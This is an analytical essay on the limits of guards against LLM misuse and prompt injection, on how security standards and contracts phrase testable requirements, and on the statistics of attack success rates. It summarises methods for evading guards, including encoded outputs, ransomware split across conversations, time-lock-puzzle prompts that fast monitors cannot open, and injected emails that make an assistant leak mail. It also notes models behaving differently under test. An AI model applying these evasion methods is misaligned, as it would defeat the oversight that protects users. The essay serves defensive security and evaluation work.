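Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, also applied Rice's theorem to the outputs of language models. They acknowledged that the theorem does not strictly apply to computers with limited memory, and looked for a result about outputs of limited length. They started from the premise that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded if the recipient can decode it. For example, an email that reads like a lunch invitation could reveal a bank balance to someone who knows the code.

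Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, and that the guard doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse. If the policy permits some texts and forbids others, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into a permitted one. A guard that sees the permitted text can't rule out that it encodes the forbidden one, so it has to treat the text as forbidden. They conclude that the policy must permit everything or nothing.

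This is compatible with the exact guards for outputs of limited length. Amer and colleagues fix the forbidden strings in advance, whereas here whether a string is forbidden depends on what its reader can decode. The standard is extremely strict, because it forbids any text that might be in code, however unlikely that is. An attacker who invented a code after reading a harmless reply could make the reply mean anything and would learn nothing from it. To learn something, the attacker has to choose a code beforehand and get the model to use it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would usually need a transformation that works without knowing the output in advance, and that models may make mistakes when applying one, although tools that run code would help.

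They also describe an attack that doesn't need a code. A user asks for the parts of a piece of ransomware in separate conversations, each part harmless by itself, and then assembles them. A guard that checks one output at a time can classify every part correctly and still fail to stop the user from getting the ransomware. The supplier could allow only outputs from an approved list, but the model would then be much less useful.

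### Guards that run out of time

Theorem 1 allows the guard unlimited time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study what a guard can do when it must run much faster than the model. They consider this the realistic case because a trustworthy guard as powerful as the model could replace the model.

Ball and colleagues' main proof uses time-lock puzzles. Anyone can quickly lock a message in such a puzzle, but opening it takes a long series of computations, each needing the result of the one before. They construct a model that opens the puzzle and follows the instruction inside. A guard that runs for much less time than the model cannot open it. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, the guard also can't tell prompts that contain one from harmless prompts.

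If the attacker shares a secret key with the model or uses the model's public key, the same holds for any guard that runs in polynomial time, even one slower than the model. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Ball and colleagues also prove that for every model there is another, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard, and that no efficient guard can tell the two models' outputs apart.

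These proofs establish that some models defeat every fast guard, but not that the model in a given product is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, but reply that flaws that looked artificial have caused real losses, as in 2016, when an attacker used one to steal over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a fair warning to anyone selling a guard for models they have not examined. The supplier of the email assistant only needs to find out whether its own model can unpack instructions that its guard misses, which it can investigate by experiment.

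### The Defense Trilemma and discrete text

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a wrapper, a component that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Let *f*(*x*) be a score for how unsafe the model's response to prompt *x* is, let τ be the threshold below which a response counts as safe, and let *D*(*x*) be the rewritten prompt. A wrapper could have three desirable properties:

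- It is continuous, so that similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, so that *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < τ.
- It is complete, so that *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for every *x*.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper has all three if *f* is continuous, some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected (roughly, all in one piece). To see why, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with *f*(*x*) = *x* and τ = 0.5. The wrapper leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and the score there equals the threshold instead of being below it.

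A response exactly at the threshold may be harmless. Proving that some responses stay above the threshold requires a further assumption, that the score rises more steeply at the boundary than the wrapper can bring it down. The mathematics is probably sound, since the proof-checking program Lean has verified it, but it is uncertain whether the conditions describe text.

Prompts are sequences of tokens, and no prompt lies halfway between "send it" and "send it now". Treated as separate points, prompts do not form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give a counterexample with a safe prompt and an unsafe one. A wrapper that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one and leaves the safe one unchanged has all three properties. With more prompts, a wrapper could replace every hostile email with a blank one and leave the rest unchanged. The theorem does not address the difficult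 part, which is recognising the hostile emails.

They answer that a continuous surface can be drawn through any finite set of observed scores, and that the theorem applies to every such surface. But the boundary point the theorem guarantees may then not correspond to any actual prompt.

They also prove that, for finite sets, a complete wrapper that preserves utility must give two different prompts the same rewrite, because it turns an attack into some safe prompt and leaves that safe prompt unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues agree that this is how such a defence works and not a failure of it. Because different prompts can have the same rewrite, the supplier should log each email before the wrapper changes it.

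Their experiments give the theorem little further support. They mapped prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, by how indirectly each asked for unsafe content and how much it appealed to authority. Of the 82 points on the map, 66 were unsafe. In the main test the wrapper changed nothing, so the prediction that all 66 would stay unsafe could not fail. In a better test, a smooth wrapper moved all 82 points. The theorem implied that three specific points would stay unsafe, and they did, but so did 65 others. Wrappers that could jump across the map did much better, with the number of unsafe points falling from 55 to zero as the permitted jump grew from one step to eight. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not cover discontinuous defences, so a supplier can avoid its limits by using one. The theorem also does not cover blocklists, output filters, retraining or human review.

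### What changes when the source matters

Suppose an assistant may send the March contract to the accountant if the user asks for it, but not if a stranger's email does. Amer and colleagues define a policy as a set of outputs, and an exact guard blocks every output in that set. If the set includes the call that sends the contract, the guard blocks the user's own request, and if it doesn't, the guard lets the stranger's request through. Such a policy cannot distinguish the two runs, whether or not it is decidable.

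A guard that reads the whole context, with the source of each part marked, has more information. The policy would then be a set of context-output pairs, and one could again ask whether that set is decidable. But the question has no answer until someone defines which actions the user wanted, and in the case of Priya's email the user may not have known.

Amer and colleagues discuss prompt injection as a reason to care about policies that depend on meaning, but they deny that it meets the conditions of their proofs. Their result about harmful instructions assumes a recipient who carries out every program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. That assumption does not hold for an agent that reads documents and sometimes obeys them.

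Vassilev's Γ has the same defect as a set of outputs, because "send the contract to the accountant" is an ordinary prompt if the user writes it but an attack if a stranger does. Glukhov and colleagues come closer to addressing the leak itself, which is one part of the problem. Their result gives a reason to doubt any guard that checks outgoing mail for private information, since the information could be encoded. But in their setting, whether a text is acceptable depends on who will read it, while in an injection it also depends on who asked for it.

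The construction by Ball and colleagues fits the stranger's email best. A fast guard that scans incoming mail could miss an instruction that the model can decode. This matters only if the model obeys an instruction found in an email, and their proofs do not imply that every model must. The unsafety score that Bhatt and colleagues use could in principle reflect where text came from, if the prompt included that information, but their experiments scored requests for unsafe content, which is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection. These theorems weaken any claim to have a perfect filter, but none proves that an email assistant must be vulnerable to prompt injection.

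### Writing the requirement as a tolerated error rate

If a requirement says that a system must never output X, and X is defined by meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues advise rewriting it as a tolerated error rate under a stated distribution of use and a stated adversary. They would keep exact rules for cases where exactness is possible, such as a named action that a monitor can observe and stop.

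The requirement must specify the adversary as well as the distribution of use, because a low error rate on ordinary mail puts no limit on the damage from attacks. Let α be the probability that a use comes from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the minimum cost of such an output. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. Suppose that one email in 10,000 is an attack, 5 per cent of attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $10,000. The expected loss is then at least five cents per email, or $50,000 per million emails, even if the guard never makes a mistake on ordinary mail.

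The email assistant's contract could replace "shall be secure against prompt injection" with two limits. The assistant shall send private mail to a stranger in at most one in 1,000 attempts by an attacker who controls one incoming email and has no copy of the product to practise on. It shall refuse at most one in 200 of users' ordinary work requests to send mail. Testers would still have to estimate both rates, and the buyer would have to decide whether the limits are acceptable, because no theorem can determine that.

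Amer and colleagues also want the contract to state who reviews the guard's mistakes, including outputs it wrongly blocks, because blocking can be dangerous too. A guard that keeps suspicious requests out of the summary might also keep out a bank's genuine warning that someone is emptying the user's account.

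## How security standards write requirements that can pass or fail

The two limits proposed for the email assistant's contract turn a negative requirement into numbers that testers can estimate. Security standards usually take the simpler approach of requiring things that an assessor can find in the product or its documentation. They did this for ordinary websites long before developers connected language models to email inboxes.

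### A goal joined to a mechanism

OWASP maintains the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of security requirements for web applications. According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, the list dates from 2008 and version 5.0.0 came out in May 2025. General standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 cover how an organisation manages security, whereas developers can apply the ASVS directly when they review code or buy software. In version 5.0, whoever checks a requirement must be able to decide whether it passes or fails.

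In *What's New in ASVS v5* (2026), Eden Yardeni, a member of the working group that writes the standard, calls its contents "positive requirements", meaning that they state which properties the code must have. For version 5, the group dropped its requirements about architecture and, for each requirement, asked whether an application would be less secure without it.

In one of Yardeni's code examples, an inventory server accepts requests with a token, a signed digital pass. The code checks that the token has not expired, that the right organisation issued it and that the signature uses the right algorithm. It does not check which service the token is for, so the server would also accept a token issued for another service. The corrected code compares the service named in the token with the server's own name. The goal is negative (nobody may get into the inventory with a token for another service),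 but a reviewer only has to check that the code makes this comparison.

Requirement 1.2.5 of version 5.0.0 states the goal and the mechanism in one sentence. The application must protect against operating-system command injection, and its calls to the operating system must either use parameterised queries or encode the input for the command line. The attack is similar to SQL injection. For example, a website that converts pictures might start the conversion program by pasting the name of an uploaded file into a command line, and a visitor could then choose a file name that the operating system reads as a further command.

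Testing cannot confirm the first half of the requirement, but the second half concerns a limited number of places in the code. A reviewer can list every call to the operating system and check that the file name is passed separately from the command or goes through the encoding. If every call meets this condition, there is good reason to believe the first half too, as with SQL injection.

The first half is still useful because the mechanism does not quite guarantee protection; encoding can be faulty, for instance. Since "and" joins the two halves, a tester who demonstrates a working command injection can fail the application even if every call uses an approved method. The tester can therefore fail an application on either half, but has to rely on the mechanism to pass it.

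A similar requirement for the email assistant would begin "The assistant protects against prompt injection and", but it is hard to finish because no known mechanism inside a language model prevents prompt injection as well as parameterised calls prevent the injection attacks they target.

### Four ways of rewriting a negative requirement

A standard can require that a named control is present, that someone has carried out an activity, that a measured value stays within a threshold, or that a successful attack has limited consequences, instead of requiring that prompt injection be absent.

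A named control for the email assistant might be: "The assistant shall pass every incoming email through a guard before the model reads it." This is easy to check. A reviewer can trace the path from the mail server to the model, or a tester can send an email containing a unique number and look for that number in the guard's log. But the requirement doesn't specify how well the guard must detect attacks. A guard that blocks only emails containing one well-known attack phrase would pass, and so would a guard that recognises last year's attacks but misses newer ones.

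Ordinary software can also follow recommended practice and still be flawed. MITRE recommends using an established framework to validate input, but warns that this does not automatically address all input validation problems. Yardeni describes two functions, one for purchases and one for refunds, that both lock the customer's wallet and the ledger before changing them, which is good practice. They take the two locks in opposite orders, so a purchase and a refund that arrive together can block each other, but an assessor who only looked for locks would pass both functions.

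An activity requirement might be: "Before each release, an outside team shall spend ten working days attacking the assistant and shall report what it finds." The assessor checks the dates, the team's independence and the report. Unlike a requirement for a named control, this one can expose a weakness that nobody anticipated when the contract was written. But the supplier would still pass if the report listed thirty ways to leak mail and the supplier released the assistant without fixing any of them. Adding "and shall fix every serious finding" would prevent that, but the supplier would then benefit from a team that finds little.

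The third form requires a result. Suppose the buyer and supplier agree on 1,000 attack emails and a success check, and write: "At most five of these emails shall lead the assistant to send private mail to a stranger." This is much closer to what the buyer cares about, since it concerns what the assistant does. However, the supplier may have trained the model on those emails, in which case the result is weak evidence of how the assistant handles other attacks. Also, an assistant that leaks on five emails meets this requirement, even though those five runs prove that it fails the original one. An attacker who obtains the list can send all 1,000, since email is almost free.

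That oddity is acceptable if the buyer has decided to tolerate some leaks, but the buyer has to make that decision openly. Estimating the true rate from such a test and choosing how many tries to allow per email are matters of measurement rather than drafting.

The last form assumes that some attacks will succeed. An example is "The assistant shall not send mail to an address outside the user's contacts until the user has approved the recipient and the text on screen." This is still a negative requirement, but it is much easier than the original because it concerns a single action that ordinary software can observe. Engineers can put the check in the code that sends mail, where the model's output cannot disable it.

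An assistant that passes could still leak data. The user may approve the message without reading it, or the recipient may be a contact whose account the attacker has taken over. An injected instruction could also slant a summary without sending anything. A cap of 20 messages an hour would stop a mass mailing, but one message can hold a complete medical record.

The boundary also has to be in the right place. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. If only the system prompt limits which records an agent shows, someone can prompt it to reveal more. They recommend using the company's existing access system to limit each search to what the user is allowed to see, before any results reach the model. That is sound advice for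 an assistant that can search a whole company's mail, but it doesn't prevent the assistant from sending a user's own mail to a stranger, because the user is allowed to see all of it.

The formula for expected loss, α × σ × λ, helps to compare the four kinds of requirement. A threshold limits σ, the attacker's chance of success, at least for the attacks in the test. Limiting the consequences reduces λ, the loss from each success. A required guard or test might reduce σ a great deal or not at all, and an assessor who confirms only that the guard exists or that the test took place does not learn how much σ fell.

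### What the AI Security Verification Standard requires

OWASP has applied the method of the ASVS to machine learning in its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels: level 1 for every AI system, level 2 for systems that face customers or handle personal data, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attackers. It recommends at least level 2 for most systems in production. The email assistant belongs at level 2 or higher because it reads private mail.

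Every requirement in the standard begins with "Verify that". *序文*, the preface to a pre-release text in a partly translated Japanese edition, explains that testing, inspection or audit must be able to establish conformance objectively, and that the standard leaves out "subjective or aspirational guidance". This would exclude a requirement such as "Secure against prompt injection".

AISVS changed a lot before publication. In June 2026 Sulin, Memisyazici and colleagues (2026), who lead the project, announced a talk about a standard with more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters. Version 1.0 has fewer than half as many requirements. Anyone who writes an AISVS requirement into a contract should therefore give the version as well as the number, as OWASP also advises. OWASP's example is v1.0-C9.4.3, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." This requirement names a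 specific control, which an assessor can check in minutes. Rotating credentials limits how long a thief can use a stolen one, but it does not make an assistant less likely to obey instructions in a stranger's email.

According to an article by Mark Beard of LRQA, a company that sells security testing, *OWASP AISVS 1.0* requires systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, to screen what a tool returns for indirect prompt injection before the model reads it. This requirement again calls for a guard. Most of the other requirements Beard lists for agents limit the consequences of an injection: human approval for high-impact actions, isolation of tools from one another, and a way to shut the agent down.

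*C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, from the same Japanese edition, contains the pre-release text of the chapter on robustness. The four sections that bear on prompt injection cover alignment testing, manipulated inputs, detection of poisoned data and the review of an agent's actions. They contain 18 requirements, which divide among the four forms as follows.

| Form | Number of draft requirements | Example (draft number, level) |
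|---|---|---|
| A named control is present | 6 | Input from untrusted sources goes through anomaly detection before the model processes it (11.6.1, level 2) |
| Somebody carried out an activity | 9 | The developer runs a set of attack tests on every release (11.1.2, level 1) |
| A measured value stays within a threshold | 1 | Adaptive attacks show no measurable loss of robustness between releases (11.2.4, level 3) |
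| A successful attack has limited consequences | 1 | Security warnings lead to closer monitoring or human intervention (11.8.3, level 3) |
| The negative requirement remains | 1 | Adversarial input cannot manipulate the review of an agent's actions (11.8.2, level 2) |

Some of these requirements could go in another row. For instance, draft requirement 11.1.3 covers an automated evaluator that measures the rate of harmful content and flags any worsening "beyond a defined threshold". It counts here as a named control rather than a threshold requirement because the developer chooses the threshold and the evaluator only has to raise a flag, so the developer could still release the model.

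That leaves 11.2.4 as the only one of the 18 that depends on how well the system resists attack. It is demanding in that it requires adaptive attacks, developed to defeat the defences in use, but it compares each release only with the one before. If the previous version of the email assistant leaked mail in 40 per cent of attempts and the new one does the same, the new one passes.

Both of the draft requirements that mention adaptive attacks are at level 3, so a supplier aiming for level 2 could have met the draft by testing only against known attacks. A level 2 requirement would have made the supplier tune its detector on harmless and hostile examples, then measure and document the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. The same requirement did not require a record of the share of attacks that the detector misses. The email assistant's supplier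 would therefore know how often the detector flags a genuine message from the bank, but might not know how often it misses a stranger's instructions.

Another draft requirement at level 3 was that developers assess whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. This possibility is a weakness in all behavioural testing, because a low attack success rate in the laboratory may then not carry over to a real inbox. An assessor can confirm that the developers looked into this, but the requirement does not state what they must do if the model does behave differently.

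Limits on consequences were more prominent in the draft chapter on agents. *0x10 C09 Orchestration and Agentic Action* required the software that runs an agent to enforce budgets for each task's time, tokens and money, and for how many times the agent could call itself. A circuit breaker would end any task that exceeded a budget. These requirements are good for stopping an agent that runs out of control, since ordinary software can count seconds and dollars reliably. But they would not stop an assistant from forwarding one email to a stranger, because that takes a few seconds and costs less than a cent, which is within any budget that lets the assistant do its job.

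### The negative requirement that remained

Draft requirement 11.8.2 builds on the requirement before it, which has the system review planned high-risk actions before carrying them out. The review could be done by a second model, a rule-based checker or a structured self-review. Under 11.8.2, adversarial input must not be able to manipulate this review. The draft's example is that the review step "cannot be overridden or bypassed through prompt injection".

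Whether anyone can verify that depends on the kind of review the supplier chose. Suppose the email assistant uses a rule-based checker that compares the recipient's address with the user's contacts and reads nothing else. The text of an email then cannot influence the verdict. The requirement is negative, but it is now a narrow claim about ordinary software, so a reviewer can confirm from the code that the checker works this way and that every outgoing message goes through it.

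If a second model reviews the action and reads the stranger's email, the email can contain instructions for the reviewer too, so the supplier has the same problem in a different component. Withholding the email protects the reviewer from those instructions, but the reviewer may then be unable to tell whether the user or the stranger asked for the message. Self-review is worse, because the model that just followed the stranger's instruction also decides whether the action was acceptable.

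All three designs would receive a verdict under the same requirement, but only the first could receive a well-founded pass. An assessor testing a second model could try a number of attacks and record a pass if none worked. That would show only that those attacks did not succeed on this occasion, when the requirement is that attacks cannot succeed. It would be better to restrict the requirement to checkers that never read untrusted text, and to set a threshold for the others.

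The chapter's draft 11.4.1, a level 1 requirement outside the four sections, was also negative. It had the assessor verify that "sensitive attributes are never directly output". The draft supplied part of a mechanism for this. An output that needs such information should give a range or a broad category, such as an age group instead of a date of birth. An assessor can check this when ordinary software fills in the field. But if a language model writes free text about a person, the assessor would again have to rule out violations for every possible prompt.

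### FINOS, ETSI and European law

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, is developing a control for generative AI called *Model Input Filtering and Sanitisation*. It requires that untrusted input be validated before it reaches the model, and that the system block or sanitise the input if validation detects a malicious pattern such as prompt injection.

The second requirement is conditional, and the condition makes a large difference. For an email *x*, let *I*(*x*) mean that it contains an injection, *D*(*x*) that the validation detects one, and *B*(*x*) that the system blocks or sanitises the email. The buyer would like to have

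*I*(*x*) → *B*(*x*)

and FINOS requires

*D*(*x*) → *B*(*x*)

If an email containing an undetected injection gets through, the first statement is false but the second is still true. A detector that never detects anything satisfies the second statement for every email, because the statement's condition never holds.

A supplier can still fail the FINOS control. It rules out a detector that logs a warning but passes the email to the model anyway. Its first requirement also lists users' questions, retrieved documents and tool output as untrusted, so a supplier that checks only what the user types would fail. A tester can verify both points by sending a well-known attack through each channel. However, the control sets no requirement on the relation between *I* and *D*, which is the hard part.

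ETSI, a European standards organisation, has a rule for drafting standards that support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital components. ETSI's *Assessment criteria* requires each requirement to have "a corresponding means of verification" and the criteria to include pass and fail verdicts. This keeps out requirements that nobody knows how to check, but it cannot ensure that the check is a good one. For example, checking whether an architecture diagram includes a guard would satisfy the rule without showing whether the guard works.

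The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to put products on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The word "known" makes an impossible demand feasible, because a manufacturer can compare its components with public lists of flaws, and nobody has a list of the undiscovered ones. The requirement is harder to apply to prompt injection, a weakness known to affect language models in general. If that counts as a known vulnerability, hardly any email assistant could go on sale. If only particular attacks count, a manufacturer can pass by blocking the ones it has heard about, even though slight variations on them still work.

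ETSI also has a baseline standard for the security of AI, EN 304 223, which grew out of a code of practice that the UK government published in 2025. The code requires developers and operators to design AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks. This is still a negative requirement, because a system withstands attacks only if they never succeed. The code also requires security testing before release, which is much easier to verify because it is an activity.

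Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the clause in the email assistant's contract. It requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. That describes the stranger's email well, although the article does not mention prompt injection. However, the technical solutions need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

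A provider can't tell from this text whether a particular guard is adequate or a leak rate of 1 per cent is low enough. Commercial guides such as *AI specific threats* try to fill the gap by linking the article to engineering controls through OWASP's list of risks and MITRE's catalogue of attacks. Such a mapping has no legal force, whereas a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* notes that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the harmonised standards, and OWASP's *AI Exchange* describes the security standard for the act as a draft.

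*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since July 2026, postponed providers' duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Most email assistants will not be high-risk, because the category depends on what a system is for. An assistant that sorts job applications in a company's inbox would probably qualify, and an applicant could try to get ahead by putting instructions to the assistant in an application.

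### The case for requiring controls

Standards rely heavily on controls and activities, even though much can pass such requirements. They do so mainly because two assessors who examine the same product should reach the same verdict. Assessors will usually agree on whether the software asks for approval before it sends a message, but two teams that attack the same assistant may well disagree about its security, since one may think of a better attack after a few days.

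Checking a control also avoids the hardest part of defining a violation, which is establishing whose instruction caused an action. A tester can check whether an approval box appears without knowing who asked for the message. The same is true of a budget, a log or a list of permitted recipients.

A small company can read its own code and confirm that every email goes through the guard, but it probably can't afford months of testing by skilled attackers. It would also have to pay for that testing again when its supplier released a new version of the model, because the measured attack success rate applies only to the old one. The code check stays valid after such an update as long as the software around the model does not change.

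A buyer can also enforce a requirement that a product can fail. Yardeni describes the new ASVS as written like an enforceable standard and lists procurement among its uses. Beard notes that a board can approve an AI policy and a purchasing department can collect assurances from vendors without anybody having checked a prompt or a permission. A supplier that promised "appropriate protection against prompt injection" can dispute what "appropriate" means, but if it promised an approval box, the buyer can check whether there is one.

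Finally, many failures are obvious. In the Superhuman leak, a tester could easily have checked a requirement that the user approve anything leaving the account. The requirement might not have stopped the attack, since users approve things carelessly, but it would at least have given the user a chance to refuse. Standards raise the minimum for suppliers that have done nothing, and there are probably many of them.

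### Conformance without security

The argument against pass-or-fail requirements is that a supplier can meet all of them and still sell an assistant that a competent attacker would break in an afternoon. Suppose an assistant meets four requirements: its guard recognises last year's attacks, an outside team has spent its allotted ten days testing and delivered a report, four of the agreed 1,000 emails cause a leak when the limit is five, and an approval box appears before each message to a new address. Users see the box thirty times a day and have stopped reading it. A stranger then writes a new kind of email that gets past the guard, and the user approves the message that leaks the data without reading the box.

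This matters because many buyers will take "conforms to level 2" to mean that the product is secure, when it means only that the product passed the checks the assessor made. The supplier has no commercial reason to correct them. What assessors examine before they sign, and how far they can be trusted, is a separate problem. Even an honest and careful assessor would have to pass this assistant, because the defect is in the requirements.

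Aurelius and Vitruvius object in *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* that a pass or fail verdict is not enough for an agent, because the same agent can act differently the next time it runs, and that someone also has to monitor it continuously. They are right about tests of the model's behaviour, but the objection is weaker for checks of ordinary code. If the function that sends mail always requires approval, that requirement holds whichever tokens the model samples. Monitoring is worthwhile in either case, though it would have trouble recognising a leak that looks like a message the user wanted.

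Requirements also influence where suppliers spend their money. If a standard requires a guard but sets no threshold for it, suppliers have reason to buy the cheapest one that qualifies. A supplier that spent the same amount redesigning its assistant to depend less on the model's judgement might make it much safer, yet fail the assessment because it has no guard. This is less of a problem in standards for established technology, because people know which mechanisms work, while some of the controls required for language models are guesses.

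The guesses also tend to accumulate, as Herley predicts for any control that nobody can show to be unnecessary. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard in addition to its list of risks, and the AISVS already has two chapters on agents and their tools. The cut from more than 400 requirements to 191 is an encouraging exception, because it shows that a committee can remove requirements without an experiment to justify each deletion.

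ASVS requirement 1.2.5 has two parts, which suggests one way to narrow the gap. The email assistant's contract could require that the assistant ask for approval before it writes to a new address, and also that no email from a stranger cause it to send private mail to that stranger. An assessor would base a pass on the first part. Under the second, a demonstrated leak would count as a failure even with every control in place.

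Few suppliers would sign that as it stands, because most expect somebody to find such an email eventually. The contract would have to attach a consequence they could accept, such as having to repair the weakness within 30 days and tell the buyer what had leaked. The buyer would then have a control that an assessor can check today and an agreed response if an attack succeeds anyway, instead of a promise that attacks cannot succeed.

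## What a measured attack success rate says

The email assistant's contract could limit leaks of private mail to one in 1,000 attempts by an attacker who controls one incoming email. This limits the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that pass the success check. The limit applies to a stated set of attacks and number of tries. The success check is the rule, program or judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded. If 12 of 3,000 attempts pass, the rate is 0.4 per cent. The same assistant can have almost any rate, depending on choices the testers make before they start.

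### What testers have to state with the rate

The measured rate depends most on the attack set. If testers replace half of their emails with old attacks that the model reliably ignores, the rate roughly halves even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The number of tries per attack matters almost as much. Suppose the testers have 100 attack emails, each of which works in 10 per cent of runs. If they send each email once, they will measure a success rate of about 10 per cent. If they send each one 20 times and count it as successful if any run leaks, they will measure about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰).

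Published comparisons have mixed these two ways of counting, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). One study of jailbreaking reported an 89 per cent success rate for a new method on Llama 2, an old Meta model, and 31 per cent for an established method. But the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each harmful request, while the established method had one. A request that works one time in 100 has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreaking technique and highly random sampling, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once.

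They add that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because most studies count the goals an attacker achieves, not the attacks that work. For the email assistant, obtaining the March contract is one goal, and testers might write fifty emails to try to get it. If one of those emails works, the success rate is 2 per cent when counting attacks and 100 per cent when counting goals, so a report has to make clear which it counts.

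Testers also have to report the configuration, including the model version and whether the guard and the approval box were on. If the box was on, they need to say how they simulated the user, since a simulated user who always clicks "no" brings the rate to zero.

The last thing to report is how many legitimate tasks the assistant still completes, because an assistant that ignores all incoming mail never leaks any. An attack can also fail because the model is not capable enough to carry it out. AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and its creators found that advanced models failed many of the tasks even without an attack, according to tairc's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*. A model that often garbles its calls to the send tool will garble some of the attacker's calls too. When the supplier moves to a more capable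 model, the attack success rate may rise even if the new model is no more likely to attempt injected instructions.

### Zero successes in 3,000 attempts

Suppose the testers make 3,000 attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no successes in 3,000 attempts is about 5 per cent, and it is smaller for any higher *p*. Statisticians therefore call 0.1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. For *n* attempts without a success, this bound is approximately 3/*n*.

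The "95 per cent" means that testers who always calculate their bounds this way will set them too low at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that this particular assistant's true attack success rate is below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the testers knew about the assistant beforehand.

The result just meets the contract's limit. But an attacker can try more than once. At 0.1 per cent per try, the probability that at least one of 10,000 independent tries succeeds is

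1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995 per cent

and the attacker can expect about ten leaks. Sending one email to each of 10,000 users would make the campaign harder to notice than sending them all to one person. A buyer who accepts a limit of one in 1,000 should therefore also ask how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody stops them.

A test that allows no leaks can also fail good products. An assistant with a true rate of 0.05 per cent, half the limit, would get through 3,000 attempts without a leak only about 22 per cent of the time. The buyer and supplier could allow one leak in a longer test, and about 4,750 attempts would then support the same bound. They have to agree on this in advance, because a supplier could otherwise repeat a test and report only the best run. An assistant whose true rate is exactly 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 3,000-attempt test, so a supplier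 that ran it 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass.

The contract also allowed at most one refusal per 200 ordinary requests to send mail. Testers can support the claim that this limit is met with about 600 such requests and no wrongful refusals.

### The average and the worst case

For an email *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that it causes a leak in one run. Testing each email in a set of *n* emails gives an estimate of their average:

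(1/*n*) × [*p*(*x*₁) + *p*(*x*₂) + … + *p*(*x*ₙ)]

The clause "shall be secure against prompt injection" requires *p*(*x*) to be zero for every email the attacker can send, so the maximum must be zero. The average can be tiny even when the maximum is 100 per cent.

Two assistants can have the same average attack success rate of 1 per cent on the same 100 emails but differ in how vulnerable they are to a persistent attacker. Suppose every email works in 1 per cent of runs against the first assistant, while against the second, one email always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen email once has the same chance of success against either. But an attacker with a private copy of the second assistant can find the email that always works in at most 100 tries, then use it to succeed every time. Against the first, even sending all 100 emails leaves a 37 per cent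 chance that none works.

The same pattern can mislead testers. Suppose that one in 100 of the emails attackers might write always works and the others never do. The testers pick 30 emails and run each of them 100 times, for a total of 3,000 attempts. There is a 74 per cent chance (0.99³⁰) that none of the 30 emails works, in which case the testers will see no leaks and report an upper bound of 0.1 per cent, although the true average is 1 per cent. Repeating an email provides information only about that email, so a bound that covers other emails has to be calculated from 30 rather than 3,000, which gives 9.5 per cent. Writing 3,000 emails by varying 30 templates would cause a milder version of the same problem.

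Real results show that repeated attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a strong attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time in a single attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within 100. The measured rates were lower probably because some cases were easy for the attacker and others very hard. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would therefore have overstated how often persistent attackers would succeed against this model, which is now several generations old.

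The distribution of success rates across requests can also change while the average stays the same. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of Llama 2's sampling, about 20 per cent of harmful requests succeeded on a single try at most settings, but the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness. Many requests had become less likely to succeed, while others had gone from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries. A supplier that checked only the single-try rate would have missed this change.

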